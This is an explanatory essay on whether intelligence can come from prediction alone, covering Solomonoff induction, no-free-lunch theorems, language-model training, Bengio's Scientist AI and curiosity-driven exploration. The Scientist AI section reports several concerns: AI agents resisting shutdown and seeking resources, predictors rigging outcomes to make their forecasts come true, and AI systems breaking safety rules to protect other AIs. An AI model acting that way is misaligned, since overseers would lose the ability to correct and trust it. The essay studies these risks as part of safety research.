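His best new evidence is an experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026) on pairs of connected neurons outside a living brain. They made both neurons fire 25 or 50 times per second for 100 milliseconds, then at either rate for another 100. After ten repetitions, the connection was stronger if the rate had risen and weaker if it had fallen. A constant rate produced no net change, even when it was 50 times per second. This contradicts the simplest version of Hebbian learning, the theory that neurons strengthen their connection by being active together, because the neurons were most active when they fired at the higher rate throughout.

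The result is good evidence about how these connections change. However, the experimenters imposed both firing rates, so the neurons weren't predicting anything, and a living cortex might use the same rule for something other than prediction. O'Reilly also overstates the argument from backpropagation's success. Engineers have tried many alternatives without finding a better one, but evolution may have found one.

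Reward plays no part in this cycle. In *Deep Predictive Learning*, O'Reilly and colleagues (2017) described the error signals as "free" because the next moment always supplies the correct answer. The procedure does have a training objective, to reduce prediction error. Dopamine appears in O'Reilly's account only in a separate mechanism, which keeps a connection ready to change until a reinforcement signal arrives. He therefore gives reward a role in the brain's learning, but not in the main procedure by which the cortex learns.

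### A predictor for every computable pattern

Ray Solomonoff worked out a purely mathematical universal learner in 1964. It predicts the next symbol in a sequence, and its definition doesn't mention a goal. It considers every program, in some fixed programming language, whose output begins with the data so far. A program that is ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves the weight. If M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, then

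P(next symbol is 1) = M(x1) / M(x)

where x1 means x followed by a 1. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe this as applying Bayes' rule to a prior that favors low complexity. The measure of complexity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data.

Suppose the data are 01010101, and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and an 18-bit program prints 01 four times and then switches to 1s. The shorter program has 2⁸, or 256, times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor assigns a probability of 256/257, or about 99.6 percent, to the next digit being 0. If a 1 comes instead, the predictor drops the shorter program and keeps the longer one.

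If a program of length ℓ generates the sequence, that program never makes a mistake, so M(x) never falls below 2^−ℓ. This method's total loss, measured as −log₂ p for each symbol, therefore never exceeds ℓ bits, however long the sequence is. By comparison, a predictor that always gives each symbol a probability of one half loses 1 bit per symbol.

Nobody can build it, because no computer can calculate the weights exactly. Some programs run forever without printing their next symbol, and no general method can identify all of them. A practical version has to limit which programs it runs and for how long, so it loses the full guarantee.

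The predictions also depend on the programming language. In another language, the program that switches to 1s might take 10 bits and the one that repeats 01 might take 18. The predictor would then assign a high probability to a 1. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a translator of some fixed length c, so switching languages adds at most c bits to the shortest program for any data. Enough data will make up for a bad choice of language. But c can be arbitrarily large, and for a short sequence the choice of language can determine the prediction.

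A bad language is even more dangerous for an agent that chooses its own actions. Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, AIXI, combines Solomonoff's predictor with a planner that maximizes reward. Suppose that, in the chosen language, the shortest programs consistent with a robot's experience predict that leaving room 1 will destroy it. A robot that avoids destruction will stay in the room and never see the evidence that would correct the prediction. The guarantee limits prediction errors on the sequence the learner sees, but doesn't ensure that the sequence will contain what the learner needs to know.

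### Why no rule is best in every possible world

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to rule out a universal learner. Suppose the robot in the four-room building has three doors to check, each either open (O) or locked (L). It has tried doors 1 and 2 and must guess whether door 3 is open. The table covers all eight combinations of open and locked doors and three rules for guessing.

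| Doors 1, 2, 3 | Same as door 2 | Opposite of door 2 | Always open |
|---|---|---|---|
| O O O | right | wrong | right |
| O O L | wrong | right | wrong |
| O L O | wrong | right | right |
| O L L | right | wrong | wrong |
| L O O | right | wrong | right |
| L O L | wrong | right | wrong |
| L L O | wrong | right | right |
| L L L | right | wrong | wrong |

Each rule is right in four of the eight rows. No other rule can do better, because the rows form pairs that differ only in door 3. The robot sees the same thing in both rows of a pair, so it makes the same guess, which is right in one row and wrong in the other. The same reasoning applies to millions of inputs, as long as we test the rule only on inputs it hasn't seen and give every labeling equal weight.

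Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that this conclusion depends on an assumption nobody has reason to make. In the door example, the assumption is that all eight rows are equally likely. Finding doors 1 and 2 locked then leaves the chance that door 3 is locked at 50 percent. Anyone who gives the rows equal probability has already assumed that the first two doors contain no information about the third, which is why no rule can learn from them.

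In the actual building, one caretaker might lock or unlock all the doors together. Suppose the rows OOO and LLL each have a probability of 35 percent, and the other six have 5 percent each. If we add up the probabilities of the rows where each rule is right, "same as door 2" is right 80 percent of the time, "always open" 50 percent and "opposite of door 2" 20 percent. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) likewise says that how well an algorithm generalizes depends on how closely it is aligned with the real world.

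Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept the more modest claim that no learner can do well in every possible world from data alone. A learner must therefore have an inductive bias, a preference for some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. The rule "same as door 2", for example, is biased toward neighboring doors being alike. The data on doors 1 and 2 can't justify this bias, because they give no reason to prefer one matching row of the table over another.

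But they also point out that many standard methods take a set of hypotheses as input along with the data. One such method picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the data. Someone who thinks the doors are all alike and someone who thinks they alternate can both use this method, and each can expect it to do about as well as their own hypotheses allow. A learning procedure can therefore be general even though each use requires an assumption about the world.

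### Is the real world simple enough?

von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, note that learning is possible only if we exclude artificial cases, such as labels that someone chose by tossing a coin. Goldblum and colleagues argue that the real world mostly excludes such cases for us. Almost all possible data sets are random noise. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length, for example, have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Real data sets are usually far easier to compress, and so have patterns that a learner can find.

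Goldblum and colleagues tested whether neural networks have a suitable bias. In one experiment, they used tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks. They turned each row into an image, with one pixel per entry, and trained networks designed for photographs on the results. Neighboring pixels in these images were unrelated, which should have put the networks at a disadvantage. The networks still predicted well on new rows, and Goldblum and colleagues attribute most of this success to a general preference for simple functions.

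They also measured how likely GPT-3, an early large language model, was to produce various number sequences. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, for example, comes from the short formula (2 + i) × i. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence grew longer, roughly as it would for Solomonoff's predictor. GPT-2 models with random parameters, which had not seen any data, also favored simple, repetitive sequences, so the preference does not come from training alone, though training made it stronger.

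These results are a good answer to the claim that every problem needs its own learning procedure, but they don't show that a preference for simplicity is enough. A secure random number generator can be a very short program, yet no practical learner can predict its output without knowing the starting number. Goldblum and colleagues mention that transformers, the networks behind most language models, fail at some simple problems with a recursive structure. The evidence may also be skewed, since people tend to collect and publish data on things they have some hope of predicting.

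### Needing a bias is different from needing a goal

A learner's inductive bias affects its expectations, which it then acts on according to its goal. With the caretaker's probabilities, a robot that finds doors 1 and 2 locked should think that door 3 is locked with probability 0.35/0.40, or 87.5 percent. A robot looking for a way out and a robot guarding the building can both use that figure. They need the same assumption about caretakers, even though an open door suits the first robot's goal and a locked door suits the second's.

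Conversely, a goal can make one guess better than another even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose all eight rows are equally likely again, but wrongly guessing "open" makes the robot crash, for a penalty of 10, while wrongly guessing "locked" makes it take a detour, for a penalty of 1. The average penalty is then 5 for always guessing "open" and 0.5 for always guessing "locked", so "locked" is the better guess even though the robot still knows nothing about door 3. The equality in the no-free-lunch theorems doesn't hold here because it depends on both kinds of mistake being equally bad.

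The no-free-lunch theorems are therefore a poor argument that learning needs a goal. They show that a learner needs some assumption about the world, which Solomonoff's predictor gets from its programming language and the cortex in O'Reilly's account gets from its wiring. A goal may well have influenced that assumption. Evolution probably favored cortical wiring that helped animals survive, and engineers keep the networks that do well on tests they care about. But a learner can keep using the same assumption after the goal changes.

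A stronger argument for needing a goal starts from limited memory and time. Solomonoff's predictor can consider every program, but a real learner has to leave things out, and serving many goals at once can make it perform worse. If a robot can't model both the doors and the daylight, a preference for simple explanations would lead it to model whichever is easier to predict, which may not be the one its owner needs.

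## Can a system learn about the world by prediction alone?

Large language models are the biggest test so far of learning by prediction. A developer divides a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. Nobody rewards the network during this stage or specifies what the text is for.

### How one word corrects a prediction

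For a text of n tokens, the training objective is the average log loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This is the four-room predictor's loss, with p now the probability that the network gave to the token that did come next.

Suppose the text so far is "The caretaker opened the", and the network knows only four tokens that could follow. It gives each one a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The next word turns out to be "window". To lower the loss, training changes each score in proportion to the gap between what happened (1 for "window", 0 for the others) and the probability that the network gave. With a step size of 1, the scores change by exactly that gap:

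| Next token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| window | 0.20 | +0.8 | 0.44 |
| box | 0.20 | −0.2 | 0.16 |
| soup | 0.10 | −0.1 | 0.09 |

The loss on this word falls from 2.32 bits to 1.17. One observation has corrected all four probabilities, and the most overestimated one has fallen the most. Actual training takes much smaller steps. It also changes the parameters that produce the scores rather than the scores themselves, so the correction also affects predictions after similar phrases.

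Now suppose the network never sees the next word. It guesses "door" and receives a reward of −1 because the guess is wrong. A common reward-based method would lower "door" to 0.34 and raise "window" and "box" to 0.27 each. All the probabilities change again, but "window" and "box" stay tied because the reward contains no information about which of them is right.

A win-or-lose reward carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when winning and losing are equally likely. If the chance of winning is q, the average is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits, or about 0.011 bits for a learner that wins one time in a thousand. A learner that gets its reward at the end of a long game also has to work out which moves led to it. By contrast, a learner that predicts a text of a thousand tokens gets a separate correction for each one.

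### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun used this difference in a well-known comparison of intelligence to a cake at the NIPS conference in 2016. Unsupervised learning is the bulk of the cake, supervised learning, which uses labels that people supply, is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry, as reported in Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019). *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) roughly estimates that reward provides a few bits for some samples, labels provide 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and predicting things like future video frames provides millions of bits per sample. In later slides, LeCun (2019) called the largest layer self-supervised learning.

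He also quoted an argument by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so experience would have to supply about 10⁵ pieces of information per second to set every connection. Only the senses provide that much. The argument assumes that experience must set each one separately, which may not be true, but it still makes a few bits of reward look inadequate.

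The comparison measures how much information a learner could take in, but not how much of it matters. LeCun warns on his own slide that the bits from prediction are unreliable. A video of a tree in the wind supplies millions of bits, nearly all of them about the positions of leaves. A single bit signalling that a robot has reached its charger may be more useful to the robot's owner than hours of that video.

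LeCun's cake slides also describe an agent that picks actions to minimize a predicted cost, part of which its designers build in permanently. He proposed prediction as the way to learn a world model, but the cost determines how the agent uses that model, so the cake was not an argument that intelligence needs no goal.

Developers of language models followed this recipe fairly closely, using a great deal of prediction, some human examples and a little reward, although later training on verifiable rewards has given reward a larger role. LeCun is nevertheless one of the best-known critics of language models. He left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. In June 2026 he more mildly called improving them "kind of a slow way" toward human-level AI,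 according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

LeCun accepts that language models write code well. He still thinks prediction is the right way to learn, but objects to what these models predict. Camera and sensor data are much messier than text, and The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* describes AMI's plan to predict in a "representation space" that leaves out unpredictable noise. The two-room system LeCun helped develop already works this way, predicting a vector instead of the next image.

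This would deal with the leaves, but some unpredictable details are vital. The four-room robot may never be able to predict where the caretaker will leave the charger, yet the charger's location is what it most needs to track.

### Is low prediction error a goal?

Training lowers a language model's loss, but low loss would be the model's goal only if the model acted to bring it about. After training, the model turns text into probabilities without calculating any loss. If it acted to make its predictions come true, it might steer users toward sending short, predictable messages. Ordinary next-token training cannot encourage this, because people wrote the text beforehand and the model's outputs cannot make it easier to predict.

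A small change to the training could create such a goal. Suppose the four-room predictor also drives the robot. The designers try many versions and keep the one with the lowest loss on the data it collects. A version that pushes against the end wall of room 1 all day will soon predict its next room perfectly, so the designers keep it. They have selected a robot that acts to keep its surroundings predictable. The formula for the loss hasn't changed, but the system's outputs now affect the data that determine its score.

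A prediction loss can steer training without becoming a goal of the trained system, as long as the system has no influence over the data. Sutton also says that next-token prediction is not a goal, though he considers this a weakness of language models.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Text contains a lot of information about the effects of actions. A network that learns to predict the last word of "She dropped the glass and it shattered" has learned something about glass. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that next-token prediction on sufficiently varied text may teach a model about both actions and their effects, with no separate procedure for either. It adds that further training on records of interactions can improve the model's predictions of consequences. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) likewise calls language models implicit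 world models, but notes that their objective does not explicitly include actions.

But a system can predict accurately without modeling what produces the data. Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton's later theory of forces explained those shapes and also applied to problems that Kepler's ellipses couldn't address. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's theory of forces.

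"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (Vafa et al., 2025) describes a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the paths in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum. The researchers then trained it a little more, to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Finally, the researchers searched for the formula that best matched the transformer's answers.

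Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. None resembled Newton's, and three didn't include distance. A comparison learner given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

This part of the test may be too strict. A light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the orbits contain little information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. That could explain some wrong answers about mass, but it less easily explains why distance is missing, since the network could work out distance from the positions.

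Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in simpler settings. One was a row of up to five positions, much like the robot's building, where an agent moves left, moves right or stays put. Every network they trained on these moves learned never to predict a step through an end wall. To test whether the networks had also learned the positions, the researchers gave them small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on where the agent was. A network that had learned the positions should give the same answer for any two sequences of moves that end in the same place.

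On the five-position row, the transformer scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 means that it always does so. A transformer that had not been trained on the moves scored 0.27. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 with that training and 0.46 without it. Both networks had therefore learned something about position from prediction, but their knowledge was far from complete.

The networks tended to confuse positions that allow the same moves, such as the three middle positions in a row of five. Networks trained on the board game Othello made similar errors. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often got pieces wrong but produced a board with exactly the right set of legal next moves. These networks had kept the distinctions that were useful for predicting the next move and blurred others. A prediction objective doesn't depend on what anyone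 will later do with the model, but it still favors learning some facts over others.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a reply to the orbit experiment, argues that the network's inductive biases were at fault, not prediction itself. A transformer starts out treating each possible coordinate as an unrelated symbol, with no indication that neighboring coordinates are close together in space. The paper's remedy is to build in general assumptions, such as smoothness in space and a focus on the recent past. With a long record of past positions, the network learned a model like Kepler's, based on the shape of the whole orbit, while with a short one it learned a model like Newton's, based on local forces. This makes sense because a few recent positions are enough to calculate the next one from a force but make it hard to fit an ellipse.

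The reply is convincing about what went wrong with these networks, and it fits the conclusion that every learner needs some bias. However, the right assumptions are easier to find when one already knows Newton's law. Both studies also trained networks on orbits alone, whereas a language model is trained on text that includes physics textbooks. This may help it state the law of gravity, but stating the law doesn't show that it can use it.

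### Facts that a model can recite but not use

A language model can learn a fact in one direction and fail to use it in the other. After training on "Plato taught Aristotle", it can answer "Who did Plato teach?" but may fail on "Who taught Aristotle?" Researchers call this the reversal curse. It may happen because the log-loss update on the sentence raises the probability of "Aristotle" after "Plato taught", but doesn't directly raise the probability of "Plato" after a question about Aristotle's teacher.

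In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) connect this failure with Blodgett's and Tolman's rats. They argue that current AI systems mostly lack latent learning, because they learn information in a form suited to the current task and can't use it flexibly when the task changes.

One of their tests used 4,096 invented codebooks, each of which assigned an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. The researchers trained a transformer from scratch, using next-token prediction, on the codebooks' definitions and many examples of messages in code. For some codebooks, they left certain symbols out of all the example messages but kept them in the definitions.

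The network could recite the definitions from memory, and it could encode messages containing the omitted symbols when the definition was in its input. Without the definition there, it scored close to zero on those symbols. It had learned the facts and the skill of applying them but couldn't combine the two. A test with reversed relations gave the same result. After training on 20,000 facts in one direction and 19,800 of them in reverse, the network still failed on the remaining 200 in reverse.

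Lampinen and colleagues also built a version of Tolman's experiment. An agent learned to find its way to 15 of the 20 objects in a maze, and the researchers then sent it to one of the other five, which it had passed many times. It did much worse on these than on the objects it had practiced reaching. Agents that learned by imitating good routes and agents that learned from reward both had trouble, so adding a reward doesn't by itself fix the problem.

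Memory helped more. The researchers let the systems consult relevant past experiences, as whole documents or episodes, during both training and testing. This nearly solved the codebook and reversal tests and improved performance in the maze, though not to the level of the practiced objects. The systems also needed training examples that showed how to use information in view. Without such examples, they scored only about 12 percent on the reversal test, even with the right document available.

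The researchers chose the useful memories themselves, so they avoided the hard problem of finding the right memory among millions. Another remedy is to write out the reversed facts before training, but then someone has to guess which questions people will ask. The failure also isn't universal, since the networks could often answer questions about facts they had never seen stated when the data contained strong associations, such as many similar birds with similar features. And if a model is trained on a large part of the internet, its training data will contain "Plato taught Aristotle" in many forms, including "Aristotle was Plato's student".

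These results count against the idea that a system that predicts everything will automatically be ready for any use. The codebook network was trained on every word of the definitions, so it could not ignore the parts it later failed to use. It stored them in a form that made the definitions predictable, but encoding a message required a different form. Rats seem to do better with far less experience, although evolution has also prepared them for things like mazes.

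### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Some AI safety researchers see the gap between predicting and acting as an advantage. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. The proposal is motivated by the concern that an AI agent with almost any goal has reasons to avoid being switched off and to gain resources, since both help it reach the goal. A system without a goal would have no such reasons. It could help with research, and it could check the actions an AI agent proposes and block the dangerous ones. Yoshua Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the Scientist AI.

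The design's central component is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030. A language model instead assigns probabilities to the words that might come next. The probability that a statement is true can differ a lot from the probability that someone would write it, because people often write things that are false.

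A predictor has no stake in future outcomes if we score it only on events that ended before it made its predictions. Otherwise, it could score well by making its predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. If we scored his predictions only on matches that had already ended, he would gain nothing by throwing a future game.

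*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes this a requirement, called consequence-invariance. Training may depend only on a fixed set of data and on prior assumptions, never on what happens after someone uses the Predictor's answers. Developers may not even choose between two versions by comparing how well each did after release. The Predictor can still answer questions about the effects of its own answers, but training never favors one effect over another. This would rule out the selection process that produced the robot stuck against the wall.

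A dangerous Predictor could still arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues put a limit on the probability of this:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialized predictors are grouped by their level of loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

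Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together. A plot might succeed, for example, only if the Predictor wrongly approves 40 separate steps. If each error had a 10 percent chance and the errors were independent, all 40 would occur with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If one faulty association makes a whole class of chemicals look harmless, all 40 errors may be almost as likely as one. R or C could then be much larger than the argument suggests. Bengio and colleagues offer reasons to think that both are small, but the theorem can't establish this.

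### Imitation, influence and the demand for agents

A system that learns to predict human writing has to predict people who lie, seek power and fear death. When it generates text, it may behave as they do, even though its training objective contains no such aims. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this imitation could explain some current misbehavior, such as AI systems breaking safety rules to protect other AIs. If so, prediction alone can produce a system that acts like an agent with goals.

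The Scientist AI design addresses this by changing the training data. Before training, a separate process would rewrite most text as a record of who said what. For example, "The bridge is safe" would become "The mayor said that the bridge is safe", and the Predictor would have to estimate whether the bridge is in fact safe. It could then treat the mayor's wish to be re-elected as one possible explanation of the sentence rather than as a pattern to continue.

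This answer is sensible, but it depends on the Predictor learning to distinguish the two kinds of statement in subjects where nearly all the evidence is what people say. Bengio and colleagues call this an assumption that needs testing. They set out what the rewriting process must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. They also acknowledge that a network could hold beliefs it can't express as statements, which would be hard to check.

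Another difficulty is that forecasts can change what they forecast. Suppose that depositors panic if a trusted system puts a bank's chance of failure above 50 percent, and that the bank has a 90 percent chance of failing if they panic and a 10 percent chance if they don't. A published forecast of either 10 or 90 percent would be accurate. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to choose between them, even though the bank is much more likely to fail if the higher one is published.

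The 2025 proposal was to predict outcomes in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or has no influence. That avoids steering the outcome, but it answers a slightly different question from the one the depositors are asking. In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates what would follow from each possible forecast, and ordinary code around it selects which forecast to release, or withholds an answer, following rules that people can inspect. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent but also estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm, so the code withholds the prediction.

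A rule for choosing the forecast that keeps the bank open is a preference about outcomes, so the complete system has something like a goal even if the Predictor inside it doesn't. This seems better than a goal hidden among billions of parameters, because people can read the rule and argue about it. But the rule works only if the Predictor's estimates of harm are right.

Many users also want an AI that does things, not one that assigns probabilities to statements. Podcast host Rob Wiblin says this was the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI until recently. Bengio has since extended the design, and he believes the Predictor can be part of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be as reliable in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

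A predictor becomes part of an agent as soon as a planner uses it to choose actions, as in the four-room building, so the extension is less of a departure than it may seem. But the 2026 safety argument doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor, or people who use an honest Predictor to do harm. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. They plan to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. A company that connects the Predictor to tools and gives it tasks would remove those limits.

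### Can a predictor learn how to think?

Steven Byrnes was once enthusiastic about building AI in roughly this way, as a cortex-like predictor without a reward signal. He lost confidence partly because he came to believe such a system would be less safe than he had thought. He also doubted that people would settle for it, because they want robots and freedom from work, and it would be hard to persuade everyone to give these up without firm proof that AI agents would cause a catastrophe.

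More fundamentally, he doubted that a predictor without reward could be very capable. He pictured the cortex as holding many small hypotheses, which gain influence both when their predictions come true and when they lead to reward. Some hypotheses make themselves true. If the hypothesis "I will move my arm" is connected to the arm's muscles, the arm moves and the prediction is correct. "I will keep my arm still" would have been correct too, so choosing between them requires something other than prediction error.

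According to Byrnes, the same applies to thoughts. "When I see a problem like this, I will break it into parts" and "When I see a problem like this, I will guess" both come true if the thinker acts on them, so training a learner only to predict itself correctly wouldn't favor the better habit. Such a learner might answer easy questions at once, as GPT-3 did, but Byrnes suspects that hard questions require learned strategies for brainstorming and giving up on dead ends. He doesn't claim to have shown that learning these strategies without reward is impossible.

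One weakness in his argument is that a language model can learn such habits by predicting the writing of people who already have them. For example, a model trained on textbooks that break problems into parts can learn to do the same. In that case, the rewards that helped select the habit were those of the people who wrote the textbooks. It is less clear how a predictor would discover a better strategy than any in its data.

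Scientist AI includes a possible answer, though its designers present it mainly as a way to improve predictions and make them easier to check. A component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. Training favors explanations that help account for the data, so it can select useful lines of thought without rewarding them for their effects on the world. Byrnes could reply that a signal which selects thoughts by their usefulness is itself a reward. If so, the Explainer learns from an intrinsic reward, but one that gives it no incentive to change the outside world.

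## How can an agent choose what to explore when no one rewards it?

A predictor can learn from a log that someone else recorded, but a robot that collects its own data has to decide where to go. If nobody has given it a task, its designers usually let it compute a reward of its own. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward at time t as

rₜ = rₜᵉ + β rₜⁱ

where rₜᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rₜⁱ is the intrinsic reward and β is the weight on the intrinsic reward. Without a task, rₜᵉ is always zero, and what the robot learns to do depends on how its designers define rₜⁱ.

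Keller and colleagues sort these definitions into three families. Curiosity rewards depend on the agent's predictions, entropy rewards on the range of states it has visited, and competence rewards on what its actions can bring about. Some methods belong to more than one family.

### Curiosity as prediction error

The simplest curious agent uses its surprise, the predictor's loss of −log₂ p, as its reward. The predictor learns from each observation, so the same move will bring less reward next time. Once the four-room robot knows rooms 1 and 2 well, it can get more reward by going through the door to room 3.

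Most programs predict a list of numbers instead of a probability. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the squared distance between prediction and outcome:

rₜⁱ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ turns an observation x into a list of features, and f predicts the next features from the current observation and action. As in LeCun's world models, the features should leave out noise without losing anything important. They should also stay stable during training, because otherwise the reward changes even when the robot has learned nothing new about the building. Burda and colleagues found that a network with fixed random parameters produced surprisingly useful features.

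*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) instead uses learned features that relate to the agent's own actions. One network predicts which action came between two consecutive observations. To do this well, it needs only features that reveal the effects of actions. A second network predicts the next features, and its error is the reward. Leaves moving outside the window don't help the first network predict whether the robot went forward or back, so the features can leave them out. The drawback is that the features may also omit important things the robot can't immediately affect, such as the caretaker's movements.

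### The noisy television

Prediction error is a bad guide when part of the world is random. Suppose room 1 has a screen that shows a circle or a square, chosen by a fair coin flip each time the robot looks. The best prediction gives each shape a probability of 0.5, so the robot gets a reward of 1 bit every time it looks, forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

Room 2 has a screen on which the two shapes alternate. The robot doesn't know this at first, but it counts the changes. After seeing n changes in a row, it expects another with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). The table gives the robot's surprise at each viewing and how much that surprise falls by the next. In these calculations, the robot already knows that the coin is fair.

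| Viewing | Alternating screen: surprise in bits | Fall by next viewing | Coin screen: surprise in bits | Fall by next viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 |

After 100 viewings of each screen, the robot has received about 6.7 bits of reward from the alternating screen and 100 from the coin screen. A robot that maximizes surprise will therefore keep watching the coin screen, where it has nothing to learn.

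Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents also received a reward for reaching the end of the maze. The television drastically slowed their learning, although some eventually reached the end consistently. One of the two kinds of agent used features learned by guessing actions, which should filter out irrelevant noise. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this filter fails when the agent can change the channel, because the changing picture is then an effect of the agent's own action.

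A learner will also keep making errors on a pattern that isn't random if it is too simple to learn the pattern or can't see what causes it. If the caretaker changes the picture on a timetable the robot can't see, the picture may as well be random to the robot.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a larger version of the two screens, a 30-by-30 grid. Half the cells produce learnable observations, and each of the others produces 200 random black or white pixels at every visit. Even a perfect model of a random cell, which would predict 0.5 for each pixel, would have an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The experiment therefore scores each agent's model only on the 450 learnable cells, since no agent could avoid the errors on the random ones.

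### Learning progress

In the table, the surprise from the coin never falls. An agent rewarded for the fall in surprise, instead of for surprise itself, gets nothing from the coin and a total of 1 bit from the alternating screen. Such an agent is rewarded for learning progress, the rate at which a learner's predictions improve. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewards for both surprise and learning progress in 1991, and learning progress was the first proposed solution to the noisy-TV problem.

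A robot can't measure its progress just by comparing its latest error with the one before. If it turned from the coin screen to a blank wall, its error would drop from 1 bit to almost zero, though it would have learned nothing. It needs to compare errors in similar situations. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, describe a system that does this in four steps:

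1. A predictor learns what each action will do in each situation.
2. A second module divides the possible situations and actions into regions and tracks the predictor's errors in each one.
3. The reward for a region is proportional to how much its errors have recently fallen.
4. The robot usually picks an action from a region with high reward, but sometimes tries another in case progress has become possible there.

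Suppose the robot can choose among four activities. It can already predict the first perfectly, the second is random, and it can learn to predict the third quickly and the fourth more slowly. The robot will start with the third, where its errors fall fastest, and move to the fourth once it stops improving there. It therefore progresses from easier to harder activities without being given a curriculum.

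In their Playground experiment, Oudeyer and his co-workers put a four-legged robot on a baby's play mat with a toy elephant it could bite, a hanging toy it could hit and a second robot that imitated its sounds. The robot began with random movements, then tried various actions on the objects, and later concentrated on actions that suited each object. The order of these stages sometimes differed between runs that started the same way. The researchers suggest that infants also seek learning progress. An infant may be interested in how her arm moves her hand, which she can learn to predict, but not in a wall, which is too easy to predict, or in the color of the next passing car, which she can't learn to predict.

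Hou and colleagues designed a version for large neural networks. Their reward is

rₜⁱ = g(oₜ, aₜ) − εₜ

where εₜ is the logarithm of the current model's squared error. The function g is a separate network that estimates the average of this quantity for the previous version of the model, given the observation oₜ and action aₜ.

An example using squared errors without the logarithm shows why an average helps. Let a circle count as 1 and a square as 0, and suppose the old model predicts 0.6 for the coin screen while the new one predicts 0.5. If a circle appears, the new model looks worse, because its error is 0.25 and the old model's is 0.16. If a square appears, the new model's error is still 0.25, but the old model's is 0.36. Averaged over both outcomes, the error has fallen from 0.26 to 0.25. If the agent compares the new error with the old average, it gets a small positive reward whichever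 shape appears.

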